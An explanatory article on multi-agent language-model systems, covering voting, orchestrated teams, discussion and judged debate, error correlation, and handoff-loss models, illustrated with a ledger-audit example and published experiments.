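# Division of Labour among Language-Model Agents: Teamwork, Debate and Review

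## What are multi-agent language-model systems, and how can their agents interact?

A multi-agent language-model system is a computer program in which two or more language-model agents work on one task and at least one reads what another has written. The agents may divide the work as a team, discuss an answer until they agree, argue opposite sides before a judge, or act as writer and reviewer. Companies use such systems for programming and web research. Safety researchers study them as a way for people to supervise models whose work is hard to check. Whether several agents do better than one depends on the task, how the agents are arranged, and how much computing each setup is allowed.

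### Models, agents and systems

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The text the model can attend to at each step is its context, which has a maximum length. The program can always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). With sampling, the same model can reason differently about a question each time and reach different answers.

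A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop and treats some of its text as commands, known as tool calls. For example, the model writes an instruction to search a folder, the program runs the search, and the result goes into the context. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in three steps. The model chooses an action from the history so far, aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment returns an observation, oₜ = E(aₜ). The program then appends both to the history, so hₜ₊₁ is hₜ followed by (aₜ, oₜ). Once the history outgrows the context, the program has to cut part of it.

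For Kim and colleagues a system remains single-agent as long as all of this happens in one loop under one model instance, even if the model goes back over its own work. The term "multi-agent" is older than language models and much wider. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025), a survey, counts people, robots and satellites as agents, and even a single finger of a robotic hand. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses a narrower definition, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes: "multiple agents (LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop) working together". (LLM stands for large language model.)

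*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes an agent as a combination of a base model, a set of tools and a system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that define its role. In most current systems, according to the paper, every agent has the same base model. The agents behave differently because each copy of the model is given different text.

The same paper proves that one model playing every role in turn produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate copies would. The proof assumes that tools behave predictably, that the rule for choosing the next role depends only on the visible history, that both setups use the same randomness, and that every role sees the whole history so far. It therefore doesn't cover systems that deliberately hide something from an agent, such as one where a reviewer sees a finished report but none of the reasoning behind it.

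### Self-consistency, the usual baseline

One model can answer the same question many times without any communication between runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many responses to the same question from a model and kept the most common final answer. Each response contained a chain of reasoning and an answer, but a small program extracted and counted only the answers.

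The voting method relies on wrong answers varying between runs. A hard problem often has several routes to its one right answer, but according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), faulty reasoning tends to lead to different answers. If a model makes the same mistake in most runs, voting will select the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 answers per question and took a vote. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with one greedy answer to 74.4%. The much weaker UL2-20B gained far less, rising from 4.1% to 7.3%. Counting each vote equally worked as well as weighting it by the probability the model gave to its own output (74.4% against 74.1%). A single GPT-4o-mini has since scored 93.2% on a sample of the same problems (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*).

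A self-consistency vote over 40 samples generates roughly 40 times as much output as a single answer. A multi-agent system also produces many attempts, so if it beats a single answer, the extra attempts alone might explain the gain. Comparing it with self-consistency at a matched budget, with both limited to the same number of tokens or the same amount of money, shows whether communication between the agents added anything.

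Voting needs answers that a program can match. Answers to a yes-or-no question such as "Is this entry wrong?" are easy to count, but written audit reports are not, because no two will agree word for word. Self-consistency is not a multi-agent method, since no run reads another's text, but some papers use the term more loosely. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels a plain majority vote "multi-agent", and *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts voting as a simple form of collaboration.

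### One ledger, four arrangements

Suppose a joinery firm asks for a check of last year's ledger. It has 1,200 entries, each with a date, an amount, an account and an invoice number, and the invoices are in a folder. Two things are certainly wrong. Entry 88 gives £1,450 where the invoice gives £1,540, and the firm paid invoice 3071 in March and again in September. Entry 590 is doubtful. It records £4,800 of work on the workshop roof as an asset, but the sum belongs under repairs if the roofer only replaced broken tiles.

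A single agent reads the entries in order, opens each invoice with a tool call, compares the figures and then lists the errors it found. If everything it reads fits in its context, it can still match the March payment when it reaches September, though it may overlook the match when the context is that long.

In a **team**, a lead agent, the orchestrator, gives each of four workers one quarter of the year and merges the summaries they send back. The workers run at the same time and each has only about 300 entries to check, so the job finishes sooner. However, the double payment is now hard to find. The March and September payments go to different workers, and each looks sound on its own. Neither worker has a reason to mention the payment it sees, and the orchestrator reads only the summaries. Kim and colleagues describe the general problem that a team has to compress its information into messages,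 which loses some of it. Passing work on through such a message is called a handoff.

**Two agents arguing.** The agents argue only about whether entry 590 is wrong, and the firm could choose between two sets of rules. Under the first, both agents answer independently, read each other's reasons and answer again, and either may change its answer. They finish when they agree, or a third agent joins so that a vote cannot tie. Under the second, the firm instructs one agent to argue that the entry is wrong and the other to defend it. They take turns quoting the invoice, and the firm's bookkeeper, or another model in that role, reads the exchange and decides.

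**A writer and a critic.** One agent drafts the full error report. A second agent, the critic, checks the draft against the invoices and reports faults, such as missing the swapped digits in entry 88. The writer revises, and the two repeat the process until the critic has no more objections or the program reaches a fixed number of rounds. For the swapped digits, the firm could replace the critic with a few lines of code that compare two numbers. That would be an external check, one that does not depend on a model's opinion, but such code could not settle the question of the roof.

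### What separates the arrangements

Multi-agent systems differ mainly in each agent's assigned goal, what the agent sees, whom it writes to, and who decides the result. The table has separate rows for the two ways of arguing over entry 590, called discussion debate and judged debate.

| Arrangement | Goals | What each agent sees | Who writes to whom | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Find the errors | The whole ledger, in one context | Nobody | The agent |
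| Team | Shared, in separate parts | Workers: their own quarter. Orchestrator: the summaries | Orchestrator to workers and back | The orchestrator |
| Discussion debate | Shared: the right answer on entry 590 | The invoice and the other agents' answers | Each agent to every other | Agreement or a vote |
| Judged debate | Opposed: each to win the ruling | Debaters: the invoice. Judge: the exchange, perhaps little else | Debaters to each other and to the judge | The judge |
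| Writer and critic | Usually shared, but the critic's instructions can set it against the writer | Both: the draft and the invoices | Writer to critic and back | The writer, or the critic by approving |

Existing classifications tend to use one or two of these columns. Kim and colleagues sort systems by who writes to whom. In their "independent" layout, workers send results to a program that only joins them together. In a "centralised" layout, messages go through an orchestrator, as in the ledger team, and in a "decentralised" one, every agent can write to every other. Their "hybrid" layout keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct contact between workers. With a hybrid layout, the ledger team's first-quarter worker could ask other workers whether they had seen invoice 3071, if something prompted it to ask.

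Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, finds that debates are commonly decided by majority vote, by a judge or by consensus, but warns that it is sometimes unclear whether "consensus" and "majority voting" each mean the same thing from one paper to another.

Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), which draws on work with dozens of teams, reports that three patterns cover the vast majority of production uses: agents work in sequence, agents work in parallel, or one agent produces output and another evaluates it in a loop. Debate is not one of the three, although it takes up a large part of the research literature.

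Surveys most often divide systems by goal. Tran and colleagues distinguish three types:

- In cooperation, the agents' separate objectives add up to one shared objective. The ledger team is an example.
- In competition, an agent puts its own objective first, and that objective may conflict with another's. One simulation in the survey has two agents manage rival restaurants and compete for 50 customers.
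- "Coopetition" mixes the two, as in a negotiation where each side wants a deal but also wants the better half of it. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), another survey, defines the term in much the same way.

The division between cooperation and competition is useful but imprecise. Tran and colleagues classify one loop between a producer and an evaluator as cooperation and another, in which a critic works on an explainer's draft, as competition, although the messages in the two loops are much alike. They treat two debaters before a judge as a hybrid, because the debaters compete with each other and each cooperates with the judge. The division is hard to apply because a "goal" here is often only a sentence in a prompt. Instructing a model to win does not by itself give it anything to gain from winning, whereas training that rewards wins does. A later section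 covers this difference.

### Two things called debate

The earliest pattern was judged debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way for a human to supervise systems whose answers are too hard to judge directly. The other patterns spread in 2023. CAMEL had two agents play a user and an assistant, while MetaGPT and ChatDev each organised a team of agents around the routines of a software firm, as an article from IEEE SMC (2025) describes. In May 2023, Du and colleagues introduced discussion debate, mostly using three copies of one model and two rounds.

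Du and colleagues called the 2018 proposal the work most similar to their own, but noted that it has humans assess the debate. The two methods also have different purposes, so they need different tests. Discussion succeeds if the group's final answer is right more often than a vote among the same agents without discussion, while judged debate succeeds if the judge, who may know much less than the debaters, rules correctly more often than without the debate. Even if discussion failed its test on every task, we still wouldn't know whether opposed arguments help a judge.

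The literature often conflates the two. Wynn and colleagues separate them in their review of earlier work, but their introduction cites studies of both kinds in one list as evidence that "multi-agent debate" improves reasoning. Their own experiments, which found that debate often lowers accuracy, cover only discussion. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, Meiklejohn (2026) complains more broadly that the first wave of papers labelled everything "multi-agent collaboration" and treated the structures as interchangeable.

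Some designs combine discussion and judged debate. Meiklejohn describes one by Liang and colleagues, also from 2023, in which two debaters are told to disagree and a judge picks the winner or calls another round. It uses the format of judged debate to get a better answer from the models, which is the purpose of discussion. The benchmark *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) accordingly sorts its methods into "collaborative" and "adversarial" debate and compares both as ways to solve problems. Jiang, Chen and colleagues combine the two the other way round in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They keep a non-expert judge but have the debaters work together to find the point on which they really differ.

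Hostile language doesn't reliably show which kind of debate is under way. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) gives its debaters either a cooperative or an adversarial instruction. The cooperative one tells agents to look for common ground and concede readily. The adversarial one tells each agent to "stress-test every position, including your own" and to agree only when genuinely convinced. An agent trying to win a ruling would have no reason to attack its own side, so even the adversarial version is a discussion.

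Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, distinguish competitive from consensus-seeking debate more exactly, by the debaters' payoffs. In their model, a competitive debater's payoff is the probability that the judge sides with it, while both debaters in a consensus-seeking debate receive the probability that they end up agreeing. Neither payoff directly rewards a correct answer. The consensus payoff is a harsh description of discussion debate, since Du and colleagues prompt agents only to give an updated answer in light of the others' answers, but it captures a pull towards agreement that later experiments measure.

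Chen and colleagues also tested both kinds on finding errors in a model's responses, a task similar to the ledger one. In a first trial with three pairs of models, competitive debate scored far below the better of the two models working alone. But the judge in that trial was the same model as one of the debaters, and could have attempted the task itself. The 2018 proposal was meant for judges who can't do the task themselves. Chen and colleagues also accept that other experiments have found competitive debate informative.

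## Why might dividing a task among copies of one model help?

The agents in most multi-agent systems are copies of one model, with the same knowledge and the same weaknesses. A general mathematical argument shows that a team of such copies can't do better than a single agent that makes perfect use of everything in its context. Most of the theoretical case for teams is therefore based on the ways real models fail to make perfect use of their context.

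### The case against teams

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. The members write M from C, so M can depend on the answer only through C. The inequality then gives

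I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I(Y; C), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Summarising C can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

The same holds for error rates. Suppose the last agent in a team reads only M and is right 70% of the time. A single agent with C could write the same messages to itself, ignore everything else, and answer as the last agent would have. It would also be right 70% of the time, and there may be a better way to use C. So one agent with all 1,200 entries could work out anything that the orchestrator in the joinery firm's team could work out from four summaries.

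*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reached a similar result through decision theory. According to the summary in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026), the proof treats a team as a network to which someone has delegated a decision. No such network can do better than a central decision-maker who has the same evidence and reasons about it perfectly. When forecasts are scored by logarithmic loss, a standard measure, the network's shortfall equals the information about the answer that the messages left out.

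Both results compare the best possible use of two bodies of information. Tran and Kiela name "perfect context utilization" as a condition of theirs. The October 2026 revision of Ao and colleagues' paper writes an agent's risk of a wrong decision as V(H) + e(H), where V(H) is the lowest risk that the available information H allows, and e(H) is the extra risk from using H badly, which the condition leaves out. The theorems against teams are about V(H), but any real model also has some e(H).

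A team can therefore outperform the single agent by bringing in evidence that the single agent lacks, which lowers V. With the same evidence, a team can still do better by lowering e, because each agent works in a shorter context or because the agents make different mistakes that cancel out in a vote.

### Agents that hold different evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an exact condition for messages to add information. Call the material that every agent receives X_shared, and the material that only one agent receives X₁, X₂ and so on up to X_K. If

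I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

then the private material is no help with the answer to anyone who already has the shared material. In that case no conversation among the agents, however long, can tell a perfect reader anything new about the answer. Copies that all receive the same prompt, as in most discussion debates, are in this position.

The condition applies to the private material taken together. Suppose three agents each know the result of one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the results leaves the chances at 50–50, but knowing all three settles the question. Someone who examined each agent's evidence separately would conclude that none of it was worth sharing.

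Splitting the joinery firm's ledger gives the workers different evidence, but the team has no more information than a single agent that can open every invoice. The team has an advantage only when one agent can't see everything, for instance because the ledger is longer than the model's maximum context, or because the firm lets only one agent open the salary records. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) has a related theorem about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. If a team can solve a task with a fixed amount of communication, however long the input, then a single agent can solve it with a fixed amount of reasoning. On such tasks, using a team allows a longer input but doesn't shorten the reasoning.

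Agents with different evidence must also report what they know, and the reader must combine it correctly; a later section covers experiments in which they failed to do so. What they report matters even when the length of the report is fixed. In one model that Ao and colleagues analyse, two service providers must both be free in the same time slot. Suppose there are 100 slots and each provider is free in only one. Two specialists each know one provider's slot, and each may send the coordinator a single digit. If both send the tens digit and the digits match, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten checks of the records to finish. If one sends the tens digit and the other the units digit, only one slot is possible and two checks are enough.

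Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that the condition concerns information and assumes a perfect reader of it. A real model often improves when it spends more computation on evidence it already has, and discussion is one way to do this. We therefore can't tell from the proposition whether discussion beats self-consistency at a matched budget; that has to be tested experimentally.

### Contexts that get worse as they grow

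Tran and Kiela extend their argument to an agent that uses its context imperfectly. They replace C with a damaged version, C̃, from which some of the relevant information is hard to recover. The inequality still guarantees that M holds no more information than C, but M may hold more than C̃, so a team with good summaries could do better than the single agent. In this treatment, though, the researcher sets the amount of damage, and it doesn't depend on how much work the agent has done.

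In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model a risk of failure that accumulates as the work proceeds, which lets them calculate how long a task must be before splitting it helps. In their model, a task is a chain of L steps and succeeds only if every step does. A step taken with c tokens in the context fails with probability ε(c), which stays level or rises as c grows. They convert this probability to a log-loss, g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c)), which is almost equal to ε(c) when ε(c) is small and can be added across steps. A task with total log-loss G succeeds with probability e^(−G).

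A single agent starts with c₀ tokens of context and adds k more at each step, so it has c₀ + kt by step t. In a team, each agent does m steps and writes a summary of s tokens, and a fresh copy continues from c₀ + s. Every handoff adds a loss h, the harm from replacing the full history with a summary, after allowing for the benefit of a shorter context. Splitting the task helps if the shorter contexts save more log-loss than the handoffs add. If the failure curve is flat, shorter contexts save nothing, and one agent does at least as well on tasks of any length. Tran and Kiela reach the same conclusion from the same premise.

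Anchan and Sen illustrate the model with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They assume:

- a failure curve of g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c
- 1,000 tokens at the start and 400 more for each transaction
- summaries of 300 tokens, and a loss of 0.02 for each handoff.

The single agent's log-loss on transaction t is then 0.007 + 0.002t. It fails about 0.9% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. Now suppose a fresh copy takes over after every transaction. Apart from the first, each copy works with 1,700 tokens, for a log-loss of 0.0105, and the handoff brings this to 0.0305. The single agent does better than that on each of the first 11 transactions and worse from the 12th on. It takes until the 22nd for the later savings to pay for the earlier handoffs. With λ for the slope of the curve, the general rule for one-step agents is that splitting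 wins when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

which here comes to 21.5.

The same formulas give these chances of getting through the whole ledger without a mistake:

| Transactions | One agent | A fresh agent for each transaction | A fresh agent for every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

The crossover depth depends on how the task is split. Agents that do one transaction each make far too many handoffs, while agents that do five each are already ahead of the single agent at the eighth transaction. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/λk), about 4.5 in this example. The table also shows that the best of the three arrangements can still be unreliable, since at 100 transactions it fails on more than four ledgers in five.

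All of these numbers are illustrative, because Anchan and Sen chose plausible parameters and did not measure them. They also point out that the calculation does not depend on having a second agent. The benefit comes from the fresh context, so a single agent that occasionally replaced its history with its own summary would save and lose the same amounts.

### A test on real ledgers

Anchan and Sen then tried to measure the failure curve and the handoff loss for an actual model, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. A pilot showed that the curve depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The prompts began with an instruction to finish with an answer line in a set format, followed by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose and then arithmetic problems. The model got between 3.5% and 6% of the problems wrong, with no clear trend, but the share of responses without the answer line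 rose from zero to 25.5%. Software that read only that line would have shown a steep decline in performance, even though the model's arithmetic hadn't changed.

The main test used generated ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with 100 ledgers of each length. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier one and identified it only by number, so an agent needed either the history or a good note. The single agent worked through each ledger in one growing conversation. In the team, each copy processed five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, any open holds and the last twelve amounts.

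In the single-agent runs, the failure rate per step climbed from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens in the context to 71% with over 36,000. The rise was far steeper than in the pilot, where the extra text was unrelated to the problem. The handoff loss was estimated by running the same five transactions twice on a separate set of ledgers, once from the full history and once from a note. The estimated loss was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so we can't be sure that a handoff causes any loss on this task.

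From these two measurements the model put the crossover at 10 transactions (the uncertainty ran from 6 to 27) and predicted that the team would win at all three lengths. It did:

| Transactions | Single agent: final balance right | Team: final balance right |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The predictions use a slightly different measure. It leaves out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too, and it requires each note to carry the balance forward correctly. On that measure, the predicted success rates were within 9 percentage points of the observed rates for both systems.

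This is good evidence that long contexts can reduce performance enough to make splitting worthwhile, but it's a narrow test of the model. All three lengths lie beyond the predicted crossover, so the runs don't show that a single agent does better on short ledgers. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of the analysis after the runs, so the close fit is less impressive than an accurate forecast would be. They used one small language model at a low reasoning setting. A language model that handles long contexts better would have a flatter curve and a later crossover.

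Each step had the same token limit in both systems, but the team also wrote notes that did not count towards it. At 20 transactions the team generated about twice as many tokens per ledger as the single agent (1,611 against 806), and at 50 about two-thirds more. At 100 the two generated nearly the same number, and the single agent also processed ten times as much input because it reread its whole history at every step. The result for the longest ledgers is therefore the hardest to explain by extra token use.

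### Voting, and mistakes that agents share

Several copies can also work on the same part of a task and vote on the answer, rather than each taking a different part. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Five such agents reach 94.2%, nine reach 98.0%, and with enough of them the vote would almost never be wrong.

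If the agents share some of their failures, adding more of them cannot bring the failure rate of a majority vote down to zero. In the simplest case that Anchan and Sen consider, all the agents give the same result with probability ρ, and otherwise they are independent. If each agent fails at rate ε, the vote's failure rate falls towards ρε as the number of agents grows, but never below it. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3, three agents are right 86.7% of the time and nine are right 92.6% of the time, but no number of them can exceed 94%.

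In this example ρ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors, but one can't work out the floor from that correlation alone. A model might err slightly more than half the time on about a third of questions, and 4% of the time on the rest. Its average error rate would still be about 20%, and the correlation between two copies' errors about 0.3. But on the hard third most copies are usually wrong, so a large vote fails on nearly all of those questions, and voting lowers accuracy from 80% to about 65%. The exception, as with self-consistency, is when the wrong answers are too scattered to outvote the right one.

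Voting should also be compared with giving all the tokens to one agent and letting it think for longer. Anchan and Sen show that, for large budgets, the better choice depends on whether the voters' shared failures produce a lower error rate than the mistakes one agent makes no matter how long it thinks. In their example, a single agent's error rate starts at 16% and approaches 8% with more thinking, so voting is better in the long run only if ρ is below about 0.5.

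### How often models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model differ from run to run, but only around a shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined this with 15 small models on Fermi estimation, the making of rough guesses at quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. After the analysis removed a model's average error on each question in each run, the remaining errors of any two copies were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032). Averaging many copies removes this remaining scatter but not the average error, which all the copies share.

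Using different models may not solve this problem, because the same study found that two models' average errors on the same questions also correlate, at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Evidence from other kinds of question suggests that different models' errors correlate there too.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard the figure was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on HuggingFace's leaderboard it was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Some excess is expected, since a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer. But more accurate models agreed on their errors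 more often, even after the researchers allowed for a shared developer, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to build a team from the best models.

Shared errors also reduce the number of votes that a panel is really worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For k voters with an average error correlation φ, a formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent voters:

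n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. By the same formula, an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and roughly 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. The label counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. In a pairwise comparison task from a different benchmark, though, the panel was again equivalent to about two independent voters.

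Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the floor directly for mathematics. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of problems from the MATH-500 test. A system that always outputs one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by choosing the most suitable model for each question, must fail on those problems too. The figure is based on 17 shared failures, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%, which supports the warning that the floor can't be inferred from correlations alone.

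Chen's limit doesn't apply to a group that can write an answer none of its members proposed. It does suggest that adding a weaker model that fails on different questions can help more than adding another strong one that fails on the same questions, if there is a way to tell when the weaker model is right. But four attempts to learn which of 15 models to trust on a given question captured almost none of the possible gain.

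### Voting at every step

Voting becomes much more powerful when agents vote on each step of a long task, because small improvements multiply. Tang, Liang and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect in 2025, which Anchan and Sen restate. A task has a depth d, its number of steps, and a width w, roughly how much each step demands. An agent gets a step right with probability u^w, so wider steps are harder, and a single agent finishes the task with probability (u^w)^d. In the team, N agents attempt each step independently, and an aggregator picks the right answer with probability r whenever at least one of them has it. The team's chance of finishing is

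[r(1 − (1 − u^w)^N)]^d

The team's relative advantage grows without limit as depth increases. It also grows with width, but levels off.

For example, if an agent gets each step right 80% of the time, and a team has three such agents and an aggregator with r = 0.95, the single agent succeeds on a ten-step task 11% of the time and the team 55%. Over twenty steps, the success rates fall to 1% and 31%.

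The theorem is correct, but the comparison is unfair because the team makes N calls at every step while the single agent makes one, and the theorem doesn't account for the extra calls. It also assumes that the agents' errors are independent. The theorem tells us little about dividing a task, although people cite it for that, because all its agents have equally long contexts and none passes work to another. Three samples from one model at each step, with a way to choose among them, would count as a team.

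*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined voting at every step with fresh contexts, and tracked the cost. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure. Leading models of the time, working alone, could usually manage five or six disks.

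MAKER works as follows:

1. A fresh agent receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns one move and the position that results.
2. The program throws the response away if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In the trials, responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, while shorter ones were wrong about once in a thousand.
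3. Further agents answer the same prompt until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. The winning position goes into the next agent's prompt.

Suppose each response is right with probability p, and all the wrong responses agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer must lead by k votes to be accepted, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). If one response in a thousand is wrong, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and requiring three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical on very long tasks. That holds only for small steps. If each agent made many moves at once, two agents would seldom produce exactly the same sequence, and the computation needed to reach agreement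 would grow exponentially. The run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and made no mistakes.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt, so the agents only had to carry it out. They accept that a short program could solve the puzzle and say they wanted to test reliable execution. Each step has one right answer, which makes votes easy to count. Errors were also close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. There were exceptions, including one step that needed 18 rounds of voting.

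Most importantly, the position of the 20 disks contains everything the next agent needs, and it fits in a line or two. Anchan and Sen estimate that a million-step chain can succeed only if the loss at each handoff is around one in a million or less, however good the voting is. Few tasks have such a compact state. To catch the second payment of invoice 3071, an agent checking one entry in the joinery firm's ledger would need a list of every invoice paid so far, and the list would grow with each entry. The agents could vote on whether entry 590, for the workshop roof, is wrong, but if one copy of the model misread the accounting rule, the others would probably misread it the same way.

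## How do cooperative teams of agents divide the work?

Every team needs a way to choose the tasks, tell each worker what to do and combine the results. The designers of the first language-model teams settled all of this in advance. In most newer systems, a lead agent makes the plan and changes it as the work goes on, though at least one large project had no lead agent.

### Pipelines of roles

MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, gave their agents job titles from a software firm. Hong and colleagues' MetaGPT starts from a one-line request, such as one for a simple card game. A "product manager" agent expands the request into a list of requirements. An "architect" reads the list and decides which files the program needs and how they connect. A "project manager" turns the design into tasks, an "engineer" writes the code and runs it, and a "QA engineer" tests the result. The agents communicate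 through documents with set formats rather than by chatting. Each agent posts its documents to a shared pool and takes from it only the kinds its role needs.

ChatDev, by Qian and colleagues, also goes from design to coding to testing, but it splits each phase into short conversations between two agents. One agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. For example, a reviewer tells a programmer what to fix, and the programmer returns new code. Qian and colleagues let the second agent ask for missing details before it answers, to stop it from inventing them. Only the agreed result goes on to the next phase. The first version of ChatDev typically finished a small program in under seven minutes, for less than a dollar.

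A fixed pipeline makes every handoff predictable, and a person can read the documents to find out where a project went wrong. But the roles mostly work one after another, so the team saves little time. The division of work also stays the same whatever the request. If the product manager misreads the request, every later agent builds on that mistake.

### A lead agent and parallel workers

A lead agent can instead divide the task after reading it. Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and a user's documents, worked this way when Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described it in June 2025. One question that Anthropic gave it was to identify all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. A run goes as follows:

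1. The lead agent works out a plan and saves it outside its context, because the program cuts the context once it passes 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several subagents, usually three to five, which run at the same time. For the board members, each might take a batch of companies.
3. Each subagent searches, assesses what it found and searches again. It returns condensed findings, not the pages it read.
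4. The lead agent combines the findings, including any that conflict, and decides whether to start more subagents.
5. A separate citation agent goes through the report and the documents and matches each claim to its source.

The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that the lead agent had to wait for every subagent to finish before it could move on. One slow search could therefore delay the whole job.

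Much of the design work went into the lead agent's instructions to the subagents. In early versions, agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and distracted one another with updates. In the version Anthropic released, the lead agent gives each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task, according to the passages Willison quotes.

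The output format can determine whether a team finds an error. The joinery firm's team would catch the double payment if the orchestrator told every worker to return a list of the invoices it had seen, because invoice 3071 would appear on two lists. But the orchestrator would have to foresee this kind of error when it wrote the instructions. If it doesn't, one worker's discovery reaches another only when the orchestrator notices that the discovery matters and passes it on. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that important details often disappear after several such handoffs.

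On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The figure is presumably relative, so it could describe a rise from about 20% to 38% or from about 50% to 95%. The team also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times what the single agent uses. Anthropic does not report giving the single agent a larger token allowance to compensate.

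Anthropic argues that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence comes from BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, where the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The 80% and the 90.2% come from different tests, so we can't conclude that tokens account for four-fifths of the team's advantage. The correlation also doesn't show whether the same tokens would have helped one agent as much as several. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

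Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports a more recent and much smaller gain. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved BrowseComp results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs. The two figures come from different tests, so they can't show how far the advantage has shrunk, but the newer one uses a more demanding baseline. In October 2026 Anthropic advised developers that using fewer subagents, and giving the main agent context and tools as it needs them, can improve quality and reduce cost and delay.

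### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Research suits a team because one search seldom interferes with another, while changes to a computer program often conflict. In 2025 Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams, partly because it offers fewer tasks that agents can do in parallel than research does.

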